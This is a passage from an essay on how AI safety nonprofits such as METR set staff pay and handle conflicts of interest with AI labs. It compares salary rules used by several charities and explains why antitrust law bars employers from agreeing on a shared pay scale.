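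Rules against holding shares are fairly clear. Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI models, bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from taking part in evaluations of it, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

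These rules will make it harder for METR to use some of the labs' former employees. A person who leaves Anthropic for METR before May 2027 can't sell most of their shares, so METR couldn't remove the conflict of interest by asking them to sell. It would have to keep them off its Anthropic work, although they might know the company better than anyone else on the team. METR lists only 25 technical staff apart from its leadership, so excluding even three or four of them would hurt that work.

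Shares in one lab can also bias an evaluator against another. Someone with Anthropic shares could benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI, and a rule that covers only shares in the company under assessment wouldn't address this conflict. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, raises a similar concern about whole organisations. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that the research company Goodfire would assess it from inside. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, though it's unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over the company.

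There are fewer rules about past and future jobs. METR helped write AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the lab or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman points out that this misses people who have just left a lab, finished consulting for one or received a job offer from one. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

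One of the METR evaluators who assessed Anthropic before its IPO was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere, but the answer about simultaneous employment on the disclosure checklist was "No", so readers who relied on the checklist would have missed the conflict. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found no mention of his OpenAI job in that report's checklist.

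Requiring people to disclose recent jobs would have very little downside. Banning them from assessing a former employer would have a far bigger one, because many people learn to do this work at labs. A four-year ban would have kept Barnes from assessing OpenAI until 2026.

METR could also require evaluators to wait a year before joining a lab they had assessed. That would weaken the incentive to please the lab, but the delay could cost someone who planned to move there about $830,000. Some candidates would want higher pay, and others would refuse the METR job. METR could instead bar anyone who starts job talks with a lab from further work on that lab. This would cost less, but it wouldn't cover people who hope for a job there and haven't yet applied.

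Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the problem goes beyond shares and jobs. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and it has worked from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would disqualify evaluators with such ties, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. Gyges also thinks METR's free model access is worth millions of dollars, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

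The last point is the hardest for METR to fix by changing its own pay or hiring rules. An evaluator with no shares and no interest in a lab job still needs the lab's permission to do the work. An alignment researcher who wrote about why people hold back from criticising labs mentioned fears that a lab would become less willing to collaborate or would make life harder for critics' colleagues. A law requiring labs to accept outside auditors could reduce this pressure.

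Labs' own safety staff usually have larger financial conflicts of interest. One person joining Anthropic to work on Claude's character decided to accept the equity for now and perhaps sell it or give it up later. A reader objected that someone in that job shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by finding that a model was unsafe. METR's findings are easier to trust because its pay doesn't include equity, though this also makes its jobs less attractive.

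### What it would cost to match the labs

Matching the labs could mean matching their base salaries, their average total compensation or the packages they give to stars. The next table shows the estimated cost to METR of different offers, based on its 25 listed technical staff, its estimated package of $455,000 and Anthropic's average of $1.28 million. Where pay exceeds $1 million, the figures include the 21% tax that nonprofits owe on the excess.

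| Offer | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|
| $100,000 more for all 25 technical staff | $2.5 million |
| Anthropic's average package for five new recruits only, compared with METR's usual package | $4.4 million |
| Anthropic's average package for all 25 technical staff | $22 million |
| One star's package of $100 million over four years | $30 million |

METR could afford the third option for a while. Total pay for these 25 people would rise from about $11 million to about $34 million a year, so the $71 million that METR raised would last about two years if it spent nothing on anything else. But if the higher pay attracted ten more people, each new hire would cost about $3.6 million a year, including a share of the raises for existing staff.

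The same $22 million could pay for 48 more people at METR's current packages, if METR could find them, or 88 people at a nonprofit that pays $250,000 including benefits. Hiring more people is a better use of the money wherever good candidates are available at those salaries, but it doesn't solve METR's problem if all 88 are junior and nobody has time to supervise them.

It makes little sense for METR to match a star researcher's pay package at a lab. Epoch argues that stars are worth so much to labs because their ideas reach huge markets and guide huge experiments. METR has neither. A brilliant evaluator might still be extremely valuable to METR, but METR should estimate that value from the evaluator's likely work there rather than from what Meta would pay.

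The case for paying $1.28 million in cash is strongest for a few experienced people who could lead new teams and are choosing between METR and a first job at a lab. It would remove most of their financial reason to choose the lab, but not Leo's, who would lose $2.5 million a year in shares alone. If each of five new team leaders allowed METR to hire four junior researchers it couldn't otherwise supervise, the extra $4.4 million in pay for the leaders would come to about $180,000 for each of the 25 people added. However, colleagues who earn a third as much for similar work may object, and some may leave.

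For most other roles, matching lab salaries would change few decisions. Event staff and many policy researchers don't have lab offers to match. A cyberforensics specialist may be choosing between METR and a security company, in which case METR's advertised salary may already be enough. Lab employees who have become rich would live much the same on either salary.

An organisation could also change its legal form so that it can offer staff its own shares. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can have shareholders but also has a stated public purpose. It said this was the best way to pursue its mission. Shares in such a company are unlikely to rise as Anthropic's did, however. Apollo charges market rates to the organisations it evaluates, so staff who held its shares would have a financial reason to keep the labs as customers.

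## Rules for setting pay, from subsistence to market rate

Charities use very different rules to set salaries. One participant in an online debate about charity pay listed eight, from paying what the employee needs to paying what the employee's work is worth, and guessed that they would produce salaries from $40,000 to $400,000.

Suppose a safety nonprofit wants to hire an engineer and an operations manager. The engineer could earn $500,000 a year at a frontier lab ($320,000 in base salary and $180,000 in equity). The operations manager could earn $110,000 at an ordinary firm. The table shows how much pay each would give up under seven rules.

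| Rule | Engineer earns | Engineer gives up | Operations manager earns | Operations manager gives up | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low flat wage | $66,000 | $434,000 (87%) | $66,000 | $44,000 (40%) | $132,000 |
| Pay by need | $60,000 | $440,000 (88%) | $105,000 | $5,000 (5%) | $165,000 |
| Formula based on seniority | $84,000 | $416,000 (83%) | $84,000 | $26,000 (24%) | $168,000 |
| Salary survey | $200,000 | $300,000 (60%) | $110,000 | $0 | $310,000 |
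| 70% of outside pay | $350,000 | $150,000 (30%) | $77,000 | $33,000 (30%) | $427,000 |
| Lab base salary | $320,000 | $180,000 (36%) | $180,000 | Gains $70,000 | $500,000 |
| Full outside pay, with voluntary sacrifice | $500,000 | Engineer decides | $110,000 | Manager decides | Up to $610,000 |

The engineer lives alone and the operations manager supports two children, so their needs differ. The formula and survey figures are invented but plausible. The operations manager's $180,000 is the least METR offered in 2024 for a junior version of its head of people job.

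The first three rules are cheap only if the engineer accepts, and few people turn down more than $400,000 a year.

### How AIM moved from nearly flat pay to pay by need

Under a flat wage, everyone earns about the same, whatever their job or what they could earn elsewhere. Ambitious Impact (AIM), which trains people to start charities in areas such as poverty and factory farming, came close to this until 2026. It had always meant to pay people according to their needs, but all its staff earned roughly £42,000 to £55,000 for full-time work, with a median of about £49,000 ($66,000). One co-founder took the lowest salary in the organisation for most of its history.

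AIM had several reasons for paying so little. It broadly accepts the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that taking much more than you need is hard to justify when the money could do far more for poorer people. Staff costs were over half its spending, and for most of its history money was the main limit on what it could do. Paying everyone similar salaries also prevented arguments about pay. The charities it helped to start copied its habits, which multiplied the savings.

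In April 2026 AIM surveyed its staff and found that 47% relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work. About 88% were saving less for the long term than they wanted, and 35% said they were at least somewhat likely to look for another job within a year if their pay stayed the same. Most didn't feel comfortable asking for the salary they needed, and AIM described a subtle culture of shame about admitting financial needs.

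AIM had also lost its preferred candidate at least three times in 18 months over a salary gap of around £5,000 a year. It concluded that low pay was a weaker test of commitment than it had thought, a test that favoured people with savings, family money or a well-paid partner.

AIM reviewed the policies of ten other organisations and considered alternatives, but kept the principle of paying by need, which 94% of its staff supported. It changed how the principle works:

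- The range for full-time staff in London is now £40,000 to £90,000. Elsewhere, AIM adjusts it by half the difference in living costs, so in a city that is 40% cheaper the range would be £32,000 to £72,000.
- Employees work out a budget that AIM never sees, then request one figure and give the main reasons for it. AIM doesn't negotiate or question how they live, and agrees if the request fits the policy and it can afford the money.
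- AIM reviews salaries every April and whenever someone's circumstances change. Seniority, experience, performance and market rates don't count.

The average salary at AIM rose by about £10,000, and requests came in well below the ceiling, although outsiders had told AIM that everyone would ask for the maximum. AIM has more than 20 staff, so the change costs roughly £200,000 a year or more. Paying the three lost candidates what they wanted would have cost about £15,000 a year, but it would not have helped the staff who were already struggling.

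It is too early to tell whether the new policy has improved recruitment. The survey may overstate hardship, since staff who hoped for a raise had a reason to report it. The people who asked for modest salaries had all joined when pay was low, and AIM expects future hires to use more of the salary range.

AIM applied the same thinking to people on its training programme. Their default stipend had stayed at £1,900 a month since 2022, losing about 17% of its value to inflation. Participants now choose an amount, normally $2,000 to $5,000 a month, and can ask for more if they need it. One reader worried that well-paid jobs at AIM would draw people away from starting charities, which often can't pay two founders £90,000 each. AIM replied that most founders don't want staff jobs, and that only four of its staff had been through the programme.

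For a safety nonprofit, the main weakness of AIM's rule is its ceiling of about $120,000. Even an engineer with a large family would earn at least $380,000 a year less than the lab offered.

### A formula that ignores need

When Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities for donors, designed its first wage formula, it considered paying by need but decided against it. Its wages already covered food and shelter in expensive cities, and it thought that beyond the basics the line between needs and wants was subjective. Asking people to argue for their needs would favour confident negotiators.

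The formula sets a base wage for each of five levels, from entry-level staff to executive director, and adds a fixed sum for every year at the charity. The base wage makes up at least 90% of anyone's pay. Part-time staff get credit for three-quarters of their full-time-equivalent years plus a quarter of their calendar years, so three years at half-time count as about 1.9 years.

The charity left out performance because it expects good work from everyone, and previous experience because that should already have affected which job a person got. It left out location because its staff work remotely and choose where to live. It also pays the same for research, communications and operations because it believes none could function without the others.

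This avoids haggling and makes pay easy to explain, but it works best when everyone could earn a similar amount elsewhere. If the engineer and the operations manager were equally senior, a safety nonprofit that paid both $84,000 would probably lose the engineer. If it paid both enough to keep the engineer, it might pay the operations manager three times what an ordinary firm would.

Need-based pay is fairly common among charities despite these objections. In December 2018 Animal Charity Evaluators surveyed 51 charities in animal advocacy and effective altruism, and 20 replied. A quarter of these said meeting individual needs was a main factor in setting pay. One paid some junior staff more than senior staff because the juniors had student debt. The survey report warned that some groups may systematically ask for less than others, and that publishing salaries set this way can reveal people's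 private circumstances. AIM's worked examples and refusal to negotiate should reduce the first problem but can't remove it, because employees still choose the figure.

### Salary surveys and lab base pay

Under a benchmark rule, an employer pays about what a named group of employers pays for the same job. When MATS reviewed its salaries, it used other nonprofits' tax returns and commercial data on the wider job market. It concluded that its new pay was fair and reasonably competitive, and published the tax-return data to encourage other organisations to do the same.

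Salary benchmarks can become circular if nonprofits mainly copy one another. If each aims to pay 5% more than last year's median, salaries will rise by 63% in ten years even if nothing else in the economy changes. If each aims for the median, pay that was too low at the start may stay too low. Commercial salary data help because they include employers outside the group.

METR uses lab pay as its benchmark and tries to compete on base salary. Under this rule, the engineer gets $180,000 less than a lab would pay, with the whole difference in equity, while the operations manager gets $70,000 more than the best job available elsewhere would pay. A nonprofit could avoid paying the operations manager this extra amount by applying the benchmark only to people labs would plausibly hire, but colleagues may then disagree about who those people are.

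### Lightcone's 70% rule

In 2021 Lightcone Infrastructure announced that it would pay "rates competitive with industry salary minus 30%". It expected salaries to start at $150,000 plus healthcare and was open to paying $315,000 to someone who would make $450,000 in industry.

Readers couldn't tell whether "competitive" meant the average programmer's salary or the best offer a person could get. Lightcone's head said he meant roughly the best offer, except in extreme cases. He later described the rule as 70% of a conservative estimate of what someone would earn in a similar industry job. For a person with offers of $500,000 from a lab and $350,000 from an ordinary firm, the first version gives 70% of the lab's offer, or $350,000, and the second might give 70% of the ordinary firm's offer, or $245,000.

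In a more recent job advert, Lightcone still promises 70% of industry pay, but with a cap of around $300,000 to $400,000, because it can't pay 70% of the $5 million salaries now on offer in AI. Depending on where the cap is set, it limits pay for anyone who could earn more than about $430,000 to $570,000 in industry. Someone who turned down $5 million would get at most 8% of that. Most of Lightcone's staff earn far less than the cap. At one point, its average salary was about $190,000 and its median about $160,000.

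The rule depends on an estimate of what each person could earn elsewhere. Lightcone's head said in 2021 that he might ask a third party for an estimate, or negotiate using whatever evidence the candidate had. He had also encouraged people to look seriously at other jobs after making them an offer, so that both sides could be confident in their choice. But candidates have a reason to exaggerate, since every extra $10,000 in estimated outside pay raises their salary by $7,000. The estimate also depends on whether equity counts. If Lightcone counted only the engineer's $320,000 base salary at the lab, it would pay $224,000 instead of $350,000.

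Taking the same percentage of salary from everyone can be much harder on people who earn less. If basic living costs are $50,000 a year, ignoring tax, the engineer's spare income falls by a third, from $450,000 to $300,000, while the operations manager's falls by more than half, from $60,000 to $27,000.

### The dispute over the hedge

One participant in the 2021 discussion defended the discount by comparing it to hiring your neighbour, a landscaper who normally charges $100 an hour, to plant a hedge between your gardens. The participant thought $100 an hour would be too much to pay her, because she wants the hedge too.

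The participant didn't work out a fair price, but one way to do so is to split the cost in proportion to how much each person benefits. If the job takes the landscaper 20 hours at her normal rate of $100 an hour, it costs $2,000. If you both value the hedge equally, you each bear $1,000, so you pay her $50 an hour. By this reasoning, a 30% discount is fair if she gets 30% of the total benefit.

One reader objected that the analogy fails when many other people benefit. If 100 households will enjoy the hedge equally, the landscaper's share of the cost is 1%, and she should charge $99 an hour. Everyone who wants the hedge could pay into a fund to hire her at her normal rate, and she could decide separately whether to contribute. Safer AI would benefit billions of people, so by this reasoning an engineer's share is close to zero.

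Most of those billions won't pay. If only ten households are willing to contribute, the landscaper, as one of them, might reasonably bear a tenth of the cost. But then an engineer who works for a bank and cares just as much about AI safety should also contribute, and Lightcone's rule doesn't require him to. The analogy supports a contribution from everyone who cares about the work, but it doesn't explain why the people who do the work should pay so much more than the others.

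Another critic argued that paying people less because they share your values gives them a reason to hide or abandon those values. The objection applies to the analogy, since a landscaper could get a better price by pretending not to want the hedge. It applies less to Lightcone's actual rule, which makes the same 30% cut for everyone it hires, however much they care.

The critics also thought a movement with so much money had no need to underpay anyone. They distinguished employers that can't afford to pay more from those that want staff to prove their loyalty. Someone replied that "can't afford" is nearly always a choice. GiveDirectly, for example, could double its salaries by giving less to poor households. That is true, but Lightcone then has to show that the money it saves does more good elsewhere than higher pay would.

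A simpler defence of the rule is that people accept it. One participant, who sometimes did paid work for Lightcone, thought 70% of the highest salary you could get was reasonable for a more enjoyable job, because the highest offers often include compensation for unpleasant work. This is an ordinary compensating differential, and nobody has to calculate who benefits from the hedge to justify it. But it doesn't justify 30% in particular, so if Lightcone can't fill its posts at that discount, it should offer a smaller one.

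### Whether nonprofits bid pay up against each other

The essay *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* argues that effective altruist employers pay too much because they compete for the same people. An organisation gains the value of a hire's work minus salary and overheads, so it has a reason to keep raising its offer as long as some gain remains.

Suppose an ordinary firm would pay an engineer $200,000 a year, and the engineer's work is worth $1 million a year to nonprofit A and $900,000 to nonprofit B. If only A is hiring, slightly more than $200,000 should be enough to hire the engineer. If both are hiring, A may have to pay $900,000 to outbid B. A donor who funds both then spends $700,000 a year more to employ someone who would have worked on AI safety anyway.

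The essay adds that bidding puts new organisations at a disadvantage because they can't match the pay at established ones. Bidding may also draw people towards the best-funded causes and tempt them to believe that those causes matter most. The essay proposes that funders set a common salary formula, or that organisations agree on one.

Several replies pointed out that salaries were far below the value that leaders placed on their staff. Leaders in the 2018 survey valued a senior hire at roughly $1 million a year. If that estimate was close to right, competition had not pushed pay close to its limit. Many staff could also earn more outside the movement, so higher pay may bring in new people as well as move existing staff between organizations.

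Competition can also move people to where they are most useful. If the engineer's work were worth $2 million to A and still $900,000 to B, A would win the bidding at about the same price, and the move would add $1.1 million of value for $700,000 in extra pay. But salary doesn't reliably show where someone is most useful. As another participant noted, an organisation may pay well because it is wasteful, has trouble hiring or just has a rich funder.

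The essay's author relied mainly on personal observation and called for an anonymous survey of what pay people would have accepted. In the discussion, the author cited an office manager's job in New York at $85,000 to $100,000, when the typical salary there was about $55,000. Someone replied that Google paid its office managers $85,000, and that setting up a new office alone was harder than running an existing one.

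The argument for a pay scale that stops nonprofits from outbidding each other is probably strongest for experienced people whom only safety nonprofits want. Coefficient Giving funds so much of the field that it may in effect be bidding against itself for them. The argument is weaker for engineers with lab offers, because Anthropic could still outbid the nonprofits.

### Why nonprofits can't agree on a pay scale

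US competition law bars competing employers from agreeing on a formula for setting pay. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025) treat an agreement between competing employers on a pay range, ceiling, starting point or benchmark as wage-fixing. Such an agreement can be illegal even if it is unwritten, goes through an intermediary or never lowers anyone's pay. The department can bring felony charges against organisations and individuals.

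Charitable status is no defence for agreeing with other employers to limit pay. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Guidance for Human Resource Professionals* (2016), which the 2025 guidelines replaced, discussed a nonprofit that wanted to agree with others on a cap for pay rises so that it could serve more people. According to the guidance, this would probably break the law, even if the nonprofits hired a shared consultant to set the pay scale. The current guidelines don't repeat the example, but they rely on a Supreme Court ruling against the National Collegiate Athletic Association, itself a nonprofit, over its limits on what student athletes could receive.

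The 2025 guidelines were issued in the last days of the Biden administration, and two Republican commissioners voted against them. But they were still in place in January 2026, according to the law firm WSGR, and the Trump administration has continued to prosecute wage-fixing. In April 2025 the Justice Department won its first jury conviction for wage-fixing, against a former executive who had conspired to hold down the pay of home health workers in Las Vegas. He was sentenced to 40 months in custody. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that in February the two agencies asked for comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors, including on labour. A nonprofit should therefore check the current position before relying on any of these documents.

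Britain has similar rules. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Competing for talent* (2025) advises employers on how to stay within competition law when they recruit and set pay. Stephenson Harwood's *Competing for Talent* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that wage-fixing includes agreements to cap or align pay, and that it can happen through industry forums or emails about "recommended pay rates". In March 2025 the authority fined sports broadcasters a total of £4.2 million for colluding on freelancers' pay. WSGR notes that one of the broadcasters' aims was to "avoid getting into a bidding war", which is what the essay wanted nonprofits to avoid.

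Some participants in the discussion thought antitrust law might not apply to charities with the same funders, or to a group that employs so few of the available workers. A lawyer who had worked on antitrust and AI safety disagreed, because the organisations are legally separate and courts would probably treat such an agreement as illegal without examining its effect on the market.

The lawyer thought a funder would run less legal risk if it capped salaries as a condition of its own grants. Some funders already limit what they will pay. Naomi N describes a formula for grants to community organisers that adjusts for living costs and allows at most $90,000 in San Francisco, including employment taxes and benefits. But if several nonprofits asked their funder to hold down one another's pay, the funder might look like the intermediary the guidelines warn about. A cap from a funder as large as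 Coefficient could also lower pay across the field almost as much as a cartel would, and drive more people to the labs.

Nonprofits can still choose low pay scales independently and learn from published salaries. Tax returns and job adverts are safer sources than a private exchange of current figures. The 2016 guidance said that sharing pay data might be lawful if a neutral third party collected it, the figures were fairly old and nobody could identify the employers. The 2025 guidelines don't include these conditions, and warn that sharing data can be illegal even through a third party.

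### Keeping voluntary sacrifice voluntary

Under the last rule in the table, the employer offers full pay and employees decide whether to take less. Few nonprofits could offer the engineer $500,000, so in practice "full pay" means the top of the employer's own scale. Animal Charity Evaluators combines this rule with its formula by letting staff accept less than the formula gives them, but neither asks nor expects them to.

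A voluntary sacrifice can become an expectation without anyone deciding this. Suppose an engineer on $200,000 waives $40,000. The next budget lists the job at $160,000, and the manager offers the next engineer $160,000. The new engineer never chose to give up the $40,000, and if the first one wants her original salary back, she now seems to be asking for a 25% raise.

AIM's history shows how strong such expectations can be. Founders of the charities it helped to start could always set their own salaries, yet most chose similar amounts despite very different circumstances. AIM thinks they copied its own pay and one another's, and that people who needed more money may never have applied. Participants in its training programme could ask for more than the default stipend, but AIM discouraged this and encouraged them to take less.

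The first protection is a written offer at full pay, made before anyone mentions a salary sacrifice. Candidates then know what they would give up and can refuse without risking the job. The budget should keep listing the full salary so that the next person gets the same offer.

Privacy also helps, because managers can't reward staff for waiving pay if they don't know who has done it. Animal Charity Evaluators is less strict about privacy, since staff who take lower wages are eligible for its public list of top donors. At AIM, executives share their own salary requests as examples. This may reassure people who need a lot, but it could worry them instead if most of the executives ask for little.

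Employees also need an easy way back to full pay. Animal Charity Evaluators lets them return to it at any time by telling the charity. It budgets for that possibility and tries to keep six to twelve months of spending in reserve. A nonprofit could also let every waiver expire after a year unless the employee renews it. Employees could then return to full pay without asking for a raise or explaining why their circumstances had changed.

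The employer has to be able to afford to restore everyone's salary. If it can't, some staff will know that taking their full pay could lead to a colleague losing their job.
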